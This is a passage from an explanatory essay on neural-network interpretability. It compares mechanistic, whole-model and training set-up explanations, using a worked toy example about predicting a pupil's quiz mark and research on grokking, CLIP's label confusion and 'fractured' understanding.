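Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about compression. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Experts have written many books of advice, but however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is more like Go, because much of what people know about the world consists of particulars, such as that a balloon is made of rubber or foil and that a child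 or a clown is often holding it. No general principle implies these facts, so a complete working description has to include them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

This is a good argument against expecting a short description that could replace a network, but a weaker one against explaining how a network does a particular thing. A sentence is enough to explain how to find a word in a dictionary, even though nobody could shorten the dictionary to one page without losing most of its contents. The account of the curve detectors is similarly short, although InceptionV1 as a whole may be impossible to summarise. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand a network trained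 on ImageNet.

The set-up can explain a good deal about what a network learns. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means taking the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 110 plus 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answered nearly all of those correctly, but it did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply until it was nearly perfect. Freeborn attributes this partly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, without which such a network keeps memorising its training pairs indefinitely.

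So a detail of the training procedure helps explain why the network learned a rule, but not how the network applies it. Nanda and colleagues had to look inside a similar network to find that it converts addition into a combination of rotations, which appear nowhere in the training code.

The main objection to relying on set-up explanations is that they describe the architecture that programmers specified, not the structure that the network learned. Kästner and Crook stress that people concerned about safety need to know the learned structure. They cite CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if someone attached a paper label reading "phone" to the apple. Ordinary testing would not have predicted this mistake, and researchers could explain it only after examining the network and finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to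 its written name. Lillicrap and Kording themselves concede that they can't say how a trained network decides whether an image shows a cat or a dog.

### Three answers about Mira

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes explanations by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it. An explanation of why somebody got a particular prediction could draw on the model's internal workings, the function it computes, its training procedure or its data. The quiz network is small enough to try several of these kinds of explanation.

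After one update on Mira's example, the network predicts a mark of 3.363 for her. A mechanistic answer goes through the units. Unit A adds 0.92 times her two hours of revision to 0.46 times her one hour of tutoring, which gives 2.30, and the next weight multiplies this by 1.95. Unit B has an activation of 1.10, which the network multiplies by −1.02. The prediction is therefore

4.485 − 1.122 = 3.363.

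A whole-model answer ignores the units and describes how the prediction would change if Mira's inputs were different. With her revision fixed at two hours, the predictions are:

| Hours of tutoring | Predicted mark |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 4.04 |
| 1 | 3.36 |
| 1.5 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1.18 |

This answers questions that the sum above doesn't answer directly. For example, if Mira asks why she didn't get a 4, we can say that she would have got one with about 43 minutes of tutoring instead of an hour. Räz discusses explanations of this kind, which give the closest inputs that would have led to a different result. Our answer to Mira is about the network, so it gives her no reason to think that less tutoring would help her. The table also doesn't explain why the predictions rise and then fall. The mechanism does. Unit B is inactive until she has had about 38 minutes of tutoring, and after that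 it lowers the prediction faster than unit A raises it.

The set-up answer is that Mira scored 3 in the quiz, the network had predicted 4, and training to reduce the squared error moved the prediction towards her score. This is correct, and neither of the other answers includes it. But the architecture, objective, learning rule and data don't determine the figure of 3.363. If the weights into unit A had started four times as large and the weight out of it a quarter as large, the network would have made the same predictions before training, but after the same update its prediction for Mira would have been about 1.86.

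Adding the starting weights and every update would make the set-up answer exact. But Räz argues that for a large network, the complete history of a prediction isn't an explanation, because it is far too long for anyone to grasp. People have to omit or simplify details, which makes the answer easier to understand but less accurate. Data attribution can help by identifying the training examples that most affected the prediction.

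### Networks that understand in fragments

The table for Mira consists of two straight lines that meet at about 38 minutes, each as easy to read as a linear regression. Freeborn describes ReLU networks in general as many linear pieces joined together, and a large network can have far more pieces than anyone could inspect.

Freeborn asks whether networks themselves understand anything. He defines a system as understanding a property of something if it contains a model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable predictions without relying on luck or memorisation. Such understanding comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness or human psychology. He argues that deep networks often have it, but that it is usually "fractured". A network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of its subject, and its abilities tend to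 consist of many locally reliable fragments instead of following from a few general principles.

If this is right, it limits both mechanistic and whole-model explanations. Researchers might correctly describe a mechanism that the network uses on the inputs they studied, then find that the network handles similar inputs differently. A curve that averages over many pupils could hide that the network treats some of them very differently. The network would still have parts that people can describe, but there might be no short account of how they fit together.

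So far this is a hypothesis about a general tendency. Freeborn's examples come from geometry, planetary motion, arithmetic and the board game Othello, and he leaves large language models for separate treatment. His network for modular addition is not fractured, since it seems to have learned one rule that works for nearly every pair of numbers. How fractured a network is may therefore depend on whether its subject has a simple rule to learn and whether training favours finding it.

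### Which explanation for which purpose

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, two tasks that need different explanations. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or standards. A scientist who uses the model for inference trusts it, at least provisionally, and should do so only after several rounds of auditing.

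For **scientific inference**, whole-model explanation is usually the best choice. Laura wants to learn about pupils, and finding out what a particular hidden unit does would tell her about her network instead. Whole-model explanation works only if the network predicts well and her question is about associations. Mechanistic explanation could become more useful here if networks turn out to have learned things that scientists haven't yet discovered. Kästner and Crook expect it to contribute to science in this way.

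How to approach **debugging** depends on what has gone wrong. When a network fails to learn, the natural place to look is the set-up. Lillicrap and Kording note that developers often plot the distribution of activations and gradients to see whether learning has stalled for some trivial reason. When a finished network makes strange mistakes, whole-model tests can show which inputs cause them. An auditor can run these tests with unrealistic inputs, although such inputs would mislead a scientist. Explaining the mistakes may then require identifying the mechanism behind them, as it did for CLIP.

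People often don't need an explanation to **predict behaviour on new inputs**. If the inputs resemble the training data, the error on a test set is a good guide. It may not be for unfamiliar inputs, and a curve fitted to familiar cases is no more reliable. Knowing the mechanism can give a reason to expect a particular failure. For example, researchers correctly predicted that very long lists would make a sparse transformer's bracket-counting circuit fail. Kästner and Crook accept that even a good mechanistic explanation won't predict everything that happens when people use a system in society. The training set-up supports only broad expectations, for instance that a network trained without weight decay is more likely to memorise.

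**Editing a model** is the task that most needs separable parts. Someone who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone has to know which weights to change and what else depends on them. A whole-model explanation can help check the result, but it can't identify the weights, because many different settings produce the same predictions. For broader changes, developers can retrain the network with different data or a different objective. Lillicrap and Kording argue that knowing how a network learned is far more useful for this than having its weights.
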